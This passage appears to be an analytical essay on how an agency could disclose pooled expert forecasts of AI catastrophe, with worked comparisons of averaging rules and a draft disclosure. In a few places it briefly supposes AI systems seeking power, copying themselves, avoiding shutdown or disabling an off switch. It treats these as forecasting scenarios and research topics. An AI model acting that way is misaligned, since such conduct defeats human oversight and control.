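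The time horizon matters as much. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe rose about 34-fold, from 0.35% by 2030 to 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose more than 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2.13%. The AI Impacts answers varied much less with the horizon. The mean was 16.2% for the question with no deadline and 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

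Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. After the tournament, participants answered again, assuming that artificial general intelligence, which they took to mean AI able to replace human labor cheaply, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. In the 2026 panel, assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplied the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030.

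Calculating an overall risk from conditional estimates also requires the probability of each condition. Suppose a forecaster accepts both of the panel's medians for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and thinks these are the only possibilities. If rapid progress has a 25% chance, the overall risk is (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%. If it has a 75% chance, the risk is 8%. An agency that quoted either the 2% or the 10% alone would be assuming, without saying so, how fast AI will develop.

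Personal estimates often leave out even more. Three researchers with experience at leading AI companies gave figures that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collected:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without a date in the cited interview.
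- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates cannot be ranked from least to most worried, because Hubinger might agree with Williams about a world without regulation but expect governments to step in, and Irving might be thinking of the whole century. Lists of well-known people's estimates have the same weakness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives figures from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and notes that people on such lists mean different things by "doom". Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which implies a chance of survival ten times smaller.

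### Who counts as an expert

Some of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 that was almost six times the superforecasters' median. For human extinction, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The two groups' record on short-range forecasts gives an agency no reason to prefer either one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they had done equally well overall. Even if one group had done better, its accuracy might not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

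Comparisons over time have a related problem. The 2026 panel's median was 10% even assuming rapid progress, lower than the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The difference could mean that experts grew less worried as AI improved, but it could equally reflect who was asked, since a median from 30 specialists can shift a lot when the membership changes.

Estimates from self-selected audiences can differ even more. The organizers of a public event at Harvard University on extinction from AI asked attendees an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years had passed since the original survey. But people who attend such an event are probably more worried about extinction from AI than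 most researchers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. An agency that surveyed only AI engineers might therefore miss relevant knowledge. If it surveyed only safety researchers, its respondents may have chosen the field because they thought the danger was serious.

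Even on a well-chosen panel, experts would disagree with one another, and each would be uncertain about their own estimate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the AI questions put to the institute's panel, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median, or even a list of every expert's best guess, leaves out the experts' own uncertainty.

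## Finding a central estimate when AI forecasts differ by orders of magnitude

Paragraph B calls for an "expected risk or central estimate", but a panel of AI forecasters supplies a list of probabilities, which may run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. To get a single figure, an agency has to combine them by a stated rule. The usual rules can turn the same list into figures that differ by more than a factor of ten, so the result means little to readers who don't know which rule produced it.

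### Five rules and an invented panel

Suppose five forecasters put the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. In the formulas below, p₁ to pₙ are the n forecasts and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | All five | Without the 50% | Without the 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 12.2% | 2.8% | 15.3% |
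| Median | the middle forecast | 1% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.87% | 0.32% | 2.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | turn each p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p); take their geometric mean, O; the answer is O ÷ (1 + O) | 1.0% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Performance-weighted average | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ | depends on the weights | | |

The arithmetic mean is high because one forecaster said 50%, which contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points. The three lowest forecasts together contribute about 0.2. The median is the third-highest of the five forecasts. With four forecasters left, it is the midpoint of the middle two.

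For the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the five probabilities, which gives 5 in 100 billion, and takes the fifth root, which is about 0.87%. This amounts to averaging the orders of magnitude. But the pooled probabilities are inconsistent. The same forecasters put the chance of *no* catastrophe at 99.99%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% and 50%, and the geometric mean of those figures is 85.05%. The two pooled probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 86%.

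Scaling both figures up proportionally so that they total 100% raises the 0.87% to 1.01%, exactly the result of the odds rule. The odds rule is therefore a corrected version of the geometric mean, and there is little reason to use the uncorrected version for probabilities.

The last rule in the table gives more weight to forecasters who did well on test questions. If the weights were 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, from the lowest forecast to the highest, the average would be 3.7%. With the weights reversed it would be 23.2%.

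### Why the mean gives the expected loss

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people. Multiplying that by each forecast gives expected deaths of 80,000, 800,000, 8 million, 80 million and 400 million. These figures average about 98 million, or 12.2% of 800 million. An agency that thought each forecaster equally likely to have the right probability should therefore expect about 98 million deaths. The median is 8 million.

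The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends taking the mean probability when one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and it is unclear which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 4%, the choice of averaging method determines whether to take it.

The main objection to the mean is that it nearly ignores differences among low forecasts, even when they reflect real knowledge. Suppose an outsider who knows little about an AI system puts the risk at 10%, while an engineer who has tested it thoroughly puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%. If the engineer's estimate were ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, the mean would still be about 5%. The odds rule would give 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

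This objection is weaker than it looks if the agency has no idea whom to trust, because a 50% chance that the outsider is right is enough to justify an estimate of 5%. If the agency knows that the engineer is better informed, it can give the engineer more weight and still use an average.

The mean also gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. On the panel of five, a forecaster who believes 10% but says 90% to get attention raises the mean by 16 points.

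### What the median ignores

That exaggeration would not move the median, since the forecaster was already above it. This is useful in surveys, where some respondents answer carelessly or misread the question.

There is also some evidence that medians are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the median forecast in the institute's 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's on the 38 questions with known answers. But the median did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

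The median resists extreme answers because it ignores how extreme they are. If the forecasters at 10% and 50% both raised their estimates to 99% after seeing alarming new evidence, the panel's median would still be 1%. An agency that reported only the median would publish the same figure as before, even though two of its five experts were now nearly certain of catastrophe. This is a serious flaw when the higher forecasts might be right.

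### The odds rule and new evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest when written in odds. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, anyone who accepts that ratio should multiply their odds of a catastrophe by ten.

Suppose all five forecasters accept such evidence. An agency could let them revise their forecasts and then pool them, or it could pool the old forecasts and then revise the result. The odds rule gives 9.3% either way. The mean gives 30.8% if the forecasters revise first and 58.2% if the agency pools first. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only the odds rule, with equal or unequal weights, always gives the same result in either order.

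A defender of the mean can reasonably reply that the agency should now give more weight to the forecaster who said 50%, because that forecast implied a much higher probability of the evidence than the others did. This reweighting raises the forecaster's share from 20% to 52%, and the weighted mean of the revised forecasts is 58.2%, the same as pooling first. The conflict arises only if the agency keeps equal weights after seeing evidence that favors one forecaster.

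The mean therefore suits a panel whose members hold rival theories, one of which may be right, while the odds rule suits people who share a theory but estimate its inputs a little differently. In the second case, one member's success doesn't discredit the others.

On past questions, the odds rule has been slightly more accurate than the mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat both on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than changing the rule.

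These tests barely distinguish between forecasts of very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% has a squared error of almost zero, even though the first forecast is a hundred times as large.

The odds rule also depends on digits that forecasters may not have thought about. If the lowest forecaster had said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the pooled figure would fall from 1.0% to 0.41%. A forecast of zero would make the pooled figure zero, regardless of the other four forecasts.

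The odds rule is also sensitive to small differences between forecasts near 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, while other publications give 99.9% or 99.99%. If his estimate replaced the highest one on the panel, the odds rule would give 2.5%, 3.9% or 6.1%, depending on which figure the agency used. The mean would be about 22% with any of the three.

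Another objection to the odds rule is that it can understate the total when an agency breaks a risk into parts. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of human extinction and a 9% chance of permanent loss of control without extinction, while a second expert gives 9% and 1%. The odds rule gives about 3.1% for each part, or 6.1% together, even though both experts put the total at 10%. The mean gives 5% for each part, which adds up to 10%.

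Some forecasters then "extremize" the pooled odds by raising them to a power such as 2.5. They reason that individuals are often too cautious and that each has only some of the evidence. Extremizing was the most accurate method in Satopää's study, but it did not help on the Metaculus questions. For the panel of five, it would produce about 1 in 94,000, which is hard to call a central estimate because it is roughly a tenth of the lowest forecast.

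### Why track records are little help

Performance weighting has the best evidence behind it in other fields. In the most widely used version, Roger Cooke's "classical model", the organizers score each expert's answers to the test questions for statistical accuracy, based on the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least that badly by chance. They combine this with a score for informativeness, so that an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

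Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 professional studies of this kind since 2006, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to test questions, or about 13 per expert. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* compares weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 62 studies and concludes that measuring performance is worthwhile. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke himself, but the comparison used cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest.

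Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot yet be checked against what happens, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to credit the forecasters who expected it. It would also take many outcomes to distinguish between forecasters who give low probabilities. Suppose one says 0.1%, another says 1%, and the event does not happen. That shifts the odds toward the 0.1% forecast by less than 1%. It would take about 330 independent events of the same sort, none of which happened, to favor that forecaster by 20 to 1.

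Organizers could instead use easier questions from the same field. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The tournament results support this description, as the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risks. Weighting by accuracy would therefore not have pointed clearly toward high or low estimates.

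On the questions about AI itself, the domain experts did forecast better than the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The four benchmark results all reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single test, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the tests were independent, would raise that to about 65 to 1. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the other group's was 2.13%. These average 7.1% with equal weights, 9.5% with weights of 3 to 1 and 11.9% with weights of 65 to 1. Giving the experts more weight for their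 benchmark forecasts assumes that people who foresaw higher test scores also understand what would make AI kill a tenth of humanity, and that assumption is much less certain than the arithmetic.

### When the forecasters form two camps

The invented panel's forecasts are spread evenly across the orders of magnitude, but real forecasts may cluster at the two ends. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes survey evidence of two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of catastrophe, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high probability.

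The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for a study. Hadshar reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The mean of the two figures is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure and 84 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, which is about a twelfth of the concerned group's figure and 14 times the sceptics'.

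The median works even worse here. If every sceptic gave a lower answer than every concerned participant, the median would depend mainly on how many people from each group were invited. With all 22 people, it would lie halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest. Inviting one more concerned person would move it to the concerned group's lowest answer, and inviting one more sceptic would move it to the sceptics' highest.

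Changing the question can narrow the gap. When the institute asked the same people about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. When it asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. An agency could average those last two figures by any method and get about 35%. The camps seem to disagree more about how soon and how completely AI could go badly wrong than about whether it could, although the broader definition of harm accounts for some of the agreement.

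### The 1994 argument against averaging

The National Research Council considered two-camp cases in its 1994 report on risk assessment, using two imaginary tests of the same chemical.

In one test, 3 of 30 mice develop tumors. The best estimate of the risk to mice is 10%, but with so few animals the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20%. In the other test, 200 of 1,000 mice develop tumors, so the risk to mice is almost exactly 20%. Scientists disagree about whether this second result applies to people at all, and they put the chance that it does at 50%.

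After converting the risks to human deaths, an agency could describe both cases as an expected 1,000 deaths a year, with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 2,000. The estimate of 1,000 is a reasonable guess at the true number in the small test, but it cannot be right in the large one, because there the chemical kills either 2,000 people a year or nobody.

The Council illustrated the danger with a hurricane that one model predicts will hit New Orleans and another predicts will hit Tampa. It would be sensible to ask how likely each model is to be right and to compare the losses if relief workers went to the wrong city, but foolish to send them to Alabama because it lies in between.

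The Council therefore advised analysts to present each theory's estimate separately, with the uncertainty that would remain if that theory were true, and to report how likely experts think each theory is. Combining these estimates could produce "misleading and perhaps meaningless hybrid risk estimates". The Council made an exception for setting priorities and allocating resources, where officials have to compare many risks at once. The National Academies committee that reviewed OMB's draft bulletin in 2007 based its caution about averaging on this argument.

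An agency following this advice would summarize the institute's study by saying that the risk is about 20% if one group is right and about 0.12% if the other is, rather than writing "10%". It would also say how much weight it gives each group.

### The reply that every choice implies a weighting

An official who has read both estimates still has to decide something. Suppose a safety rule would remove the risk completely and would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe. Judged by expected loss, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%. If the official gives the concerned group a probability w of being right, the overall risk in percent is:

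20w + 0.12(1 − w)

This exceeds 1 when w is more than about 4.4%. An official who rejects the rule is therefore acting as if the concerned group had less than about a 4.4% chance of being right, even without naming a figure.

Postponing the decision does not avoid this. Adam Finkel, a member of the 1994 committee, wrote in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* that a scientist can reserve judgement when the evidence is unclear, but a regulator who does so has in effect judged the status quo acceptable. Waiting may still be best if better evidence is coming soon, but whether that evidence is worth the delay depends on how likely each group is to be right.

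The reply applies only to officials who want to minimize expected loss. An official who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would adopt the rule however small w was, so nobody could infer the official's beliefs from the decision.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different steps. The Council objected to publishing an average in place of the theories behind it, but did not object to weighting the theories. Another appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, disagreed with Finkel about how cautious estimates should be. It accepted that the expected value is in theory the best single number for a decision, but still favored showing officials the probability of each outcome. Finkel reported that the whole committee agreed at least that analysts should not report the average alone.

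Keeping the camps separate until the end of the calculation also has a practical advantage, because they may disagree about which precautions would work as well as about the size of the risk. Suppose a rule requires an off switch on every powerful AI system. The switch would remove 90% of a 0.12% risk if AI is a controllable tool, but an uncontrollable agent would disable the switch, and the 20% risk would remain.

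With equal weights, the rule reduces the risk by an average of 0.054 percentage points. An analyst who pooled first would start from a risk of about 10%, assume that the switch was 45% effective on average, and credit the rule with a 4.5-point reduction, more than 80 times the correct figure. The mean is the right summary for expected loss only if the rival theories agree about what the agency's options would do, and for AI they probably don't.

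### Disagreement between experts and one expert's own doubt

The pooling rules so far use a single number from each forecaster and don't account for how firmly the forecaster holds it. One forecaster might say 10% after averaging two theories, one giving 19% and the other 1%. Another might say 10% because a single theory implies it. Both would accept the same bets today, but an experiment that ruled out one of the first forecaster's theories would move that forecaster's estimate to 19% or 1%, and might not change the second forecaster's estimate.

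For an equally weighted panel, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central answers

When probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, it makes sense to measure their variance on the logarithm of the odds. On a base-10 scale, the five central estimates have a variance of about 2.0. If each forecaster is also unsure of the odds by a factor of ten, meaning a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, the total variance is about 3.0. Listing only the five central estimates would leave out about a third of that variance.

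Conversely, if all five experts said 1% but each was unsure by a factor of 100, a table of their answers would look like a firm consensus.

### Why the lowest and highest forecasts are not bounds

The lowest and highest forecasts in the invented panel, 0.01% and 50%, are each a forecaster's best guess, so an agency should not report them as the bounds specified in Paragraph B. The forecaster who said 50% presumably thinks the risk could well be higher, and the one who said 0.01% may not rule out 0.1%.

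The range also depends on how many people the agency asks. Asking more people widens it, whereas collecting more evidence about a chemical usually narrows it. If forecasters are a random sample from a larger group, the chance that the next person's answer falls between the lowest and highest so far is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number already asked. This chance is 67% for a panel of five and 98% for a panel of 100. Neither figure is the chance that the range contains the true value.

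A selected list is worse than a random sample because the choice to include one person can set the upper or lower bound. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 11 well-known people. Without Yann LeCun, the lowest would be 10%, more than a thousand times his estimate.

A better method is to ask each forecaster for a range as well as a best guess, and then pool the full distributions. Suppose again that each of the five is unsure of the odds by a factor of ten, and that this uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Averaging the five curves gives a 5th percentile of about 0.0016% and a 95th percentile of about 87%. These are closer to bounds in the law's sense, and they are much wider than the range from 0.01% to 50%.

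It is less clear what quantity such percentiles bound. The solvent in the invented town causes a definite number of cancers, which scientists could in principle discover, but an AI catastrophe will either happen or not, and nobody will ever observe that its probability was 3%. To give forecasters a question they can answer, an agency could define the "true risk" as the probability that a well-informed panel would give after some specified further research, and ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles of that figure.

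Pooling also cannot correct an error that all the forecasters share, just as EPA's arsenic range could not account for assumptions that EPA had left out of it. AI forecasters read much of the same research and argue with the same people, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and no one could detect this from how much their forecasts differ.

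## Writing the five disclosures for an AI catastrophe estimate

An agency that relied on forecasts of AI catastrophe in an influential analysis would have to make the five disclosures in Paragraph B. It could make most of them by describing the forecasts accurately. The central estimate is harder, because the agency must choose among one pooled figure, a figure for each camp of forecasters, a figure for each scenario, and no figure.

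### A draft statement

The draft below is for an imaginary agency but uses real forecasts. It addresses the death of more than 10% of humanity because the most recent expert panel answered a question about that outcome.

> *This statement is an illustration that no agency has issued.*
>
> The risk is that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period.
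>
> 1. **Populations.** The estimate covers everyone alive at the start of that period, including people born after today. It does not count people who would never be born because of the catastrophe. The agency has no separate estimate for any country, age group or occupation.
> 2. **Central estimate.** The median AI expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, gave a probability of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The agency has not estimated how likely each scenario is, so it gives no overall figure.
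> 3. **Bounds.** The agency has no upper or lower bound for this probability, and the 2% and 10% figures are not bounds. As a guide to how far experts differ, the middle half of the AI experts in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%.
> 4. **Uncertainties.** Experts disagree mainly about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Research on each question could narrow the disagreement, but probably not by much before 2030.
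> 5. **Studies.** For the catastrophe defined above, the 2022 tournament produced medians of 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. A 2024 RAND assessment found no compelling evidence that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that officials should not rely on any such figure. The agency has not averaged these results, because they concern different outcomes, periods and groups of people.

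### Who counts as the population

The statute calls for "each population addressed by any estimate", so the population to disclose depends on what the forecasters estimated. If the five-year period began in 2095, many of the people at risk would not have been born by 2026, so an estimate that runs to 2100 includes some future people. Ordinary drinking water rules also cover future people, since EPA expected its PFAS limits to prevent illness over several decades.

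The panel's question does not count people who would never exist because humanity had died out, and "public health effects" most naturally means illness and death among people who live at some point. An agency using OMB's looser phrase "risk effects" would have more room to include people who would never exist, but the text does not require it to.

Including future lives could overwhelm everything else in the analysis. If an agency assumed that 100 trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, the same as a 1.25% risk of killing everyone now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An agency that wanted to count future lives should report them on a separate line so that readers can exclude them.

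Readers also can't infer much about any one person's risk from the global figure. If there is a 10% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies, the average risk for people alive at the time is at least 1%, and as much as 10% if the disaster kills everyone. Some people would face a risk far above the average.

This matters most for smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The first victims might include hospital patients who depend on electrical equipment, if the power failed, or civilians near a battlefield, if a weapon malfunctioned. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate how vulnerable different sectors and groups were, which could help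 an agency decide whom to assess separately. Until the agency has assessed those groups, it can only say that it has no figure for them, as EPA did for people especially susceptible to arsenic.

### Four ways to report the central estimate

Whichever option it chooses, the agency has to state the statistic, the outcome, the time horizon and the panel. "Experts put the risk at 5%" doesn't properly specify any of them. The panel matters because the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question, about three times the AI researchers' mean.

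| What the agency reports | Example, by 2100 | What an official can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled figure | about 10% | compare expected losses with costs | suggests that experts agree on roughly 10% |
| A figure for each camp | 20% and 0.12% | test a rule against each view | suggests that expert opinion is split evenly |
| A figure for each scenario | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | revise the estimate as AI develops | looks like a lower and an upper bound |
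| No figure, with a reason | none | decide on other grounds | looks like a finding of no risk |

The first two rows draw on the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters and cover extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. The third draws on the 2026 panel and covers a different outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity.

A pooled figure is convenient for a cost-benefit analysis because the agency needs one number to multiply. But the agency would have to disclose that the 10% in the table is the mean of the two camps' medians, because another pooling rule would give a very different figure.

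Reporting each group's median separately avoids presenting a combined figure that may match nobody's view. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eight weeks of reading and discussion moved the concerned group's median only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so an official can't infer from the groups' equal sizes how many experts hold each view. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the institute found the concerned participants through staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

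The labels can also mislead, because many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. Their 0.12% is 12 times 1 in 10,000, the top of EPA's usual target range for an individual's lifetime cancer risk.

Giving figures by scenario lets officials check part of the estimate. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, so within a few years an agency should have a fair idea of which is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave estimates for earlier dates, putting the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

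These figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The panel was asked to imagine a world in which progress turned out to be slow, perhaps because the technology was difficult. That differs from a world in which regulation slowed companies in one country while companies elsewhere carried on. The forecasts also include whatever precautions each forecaster expects. Some panel members thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If a forecast is low because it assumes those laws will pass, it isn't a reason to oppose them.

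### When an agency could leave the figure out

An agency that gave no figure could cite the phrase "to the extent practicable", and it would have precedents. In 2024, RAND declined to give a probability for AI catastrophe. According to the National Academies' review of OMB's draft bulletin, a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission called the probability of a major reactor accident low but said that nobody would ever know its "exact magnitude".

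The same review offers NASA as a warning. The agency considered numerical safety goals in 1969 and dropped them, explaining that managers would treat the numbers as absolute judgements. After the *Challenger* accident of 1986, it emerged that NASA had also dropped them because early estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure were so high that publishing them would have threatened the space program politically. The National Academies committee raised a similar worry about OMB's phrase "where feasible", asking whether an agency might hold studies with unwelcome results to a higher standard of feasibility.

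An agency could reduce that suspicion by saying what it had tried, why the result was unusable, and what evidence would change its mind. EPA's reason for omitting central estimates from screening assessments would not apply here, because nobody has a deliberately cautious calculation showing that the risk from AI is too small to matter. The agency also could not justify leaving a probability out of the public statement if it had used one in its own cost-benefit analysis.

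For most rules, scenario figures are the best main entry, because they come from one panel answering one question and later events will help show which of them applies. The two camps' figures belong beside them when a rule would work under one camp's view of AI and fail under the other's. Leaving out a figure is reasonable only if the decision does not depend on one.

### Why the draft gives no bounds

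The range in item three shows how much best guesses vary, and it does not set upper and lower bounds on the risk. Its upper end is 48 times its lower end, even though it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the AI experts' estimates. It also leaves out the superforecasters, three-quarters of whom put the probability of extinction at 1% or less.

A wide range can also alarm people needlessly. The National Research Council pointed out in 1989 that such a range can make a disaster seem "possible" even when every expert considers it extremely unlikely. The statute requires only "appropriate" bounds, so the agency may leave the bounds out until it has asked forecasters for their own 5th and 95th percentiles.

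### Which research would narrow the disagreement

The four uncertainties in the draft come from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the two camps. The studies in the table are examples of what an agency might propose.

| What experts disagree about | A study that could help |
|---|---|
| How soon AI will far exceed people at everything that matters | trials on physical work and on the rare, awkward tasks that sceptics expect to need people for longest |
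| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | independent tests of whether AI systems seek power, copy themselves or avoid shutdown |
| Whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI | a secure review of whether anyone could make a pathogen capable of causing extinction |
| How well society would respond | a record of what governments and companies do after each serious AI accident |

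Both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Their disagreement about timing was over when AI would go on to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

An agency should be modest about what research can achieve. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about which events would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. The researchers scored the questions on a scale where 100% means learning with certainty whether AI will cause extinction.

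The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. The best popular question from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. These scores are rough because they come from only eight forecasters, but the camps study had a similar result. One of its most useful questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides by 2030.

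The two groups also look for different evidence. Sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI harmfully seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals. Research focused on one group's questions might not change the other group's views.

### Reconciling the studies

The statute requires disclosure of studies only if they are peer-reviewed, which would leave out most of these forecasts. The draft follows FDA's wider practice and lists unreviewed work too.

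Some of the conflicts disappear once the agency looks at the questions, but others cast doubt on the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that this would happen through human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it should not be more probable than the outcome itself. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that wording alone can double a median.

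The survey paper cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. An agency should therefore present the 5% as the answer to one version of the question. The survey's 15% response rate is normal for its size, but it could bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

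The difference between the tournament's estimates of 12% and 2.13% is harder to explain, since both groups answered the same question over the same period. The agency should state that it has no data to show which estimate is more accurate.

### The case against publishing any number

Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, object to using these probabilities in public policy, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

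- Past cases. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI.
- A reliable model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- The forecaster's record. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scores barely punish a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks.

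To illustrate the last point, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on rare events. Nobody could assemble even 1,000 suitable tests for disasters on this scale, so the conclusion still holds.

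They also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the forecasts might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for political argument, but an agency applying Paragraph B could not follow it, because the law requires the agency to disclose every significant uncertainty it identifies, in either direction.

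Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that imposes burdens on people should be able to explain why, and citing a panel's 10% estimate explains little. A probability is also an unreliable guide to how alarmed someone is. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

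Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that combining many hunches only produces another hunch, and that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. The risk of distraction is a good reason to report present harms as well, but it doesn't affect whether the forecasts are right.

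### The replies, and what each side might accept

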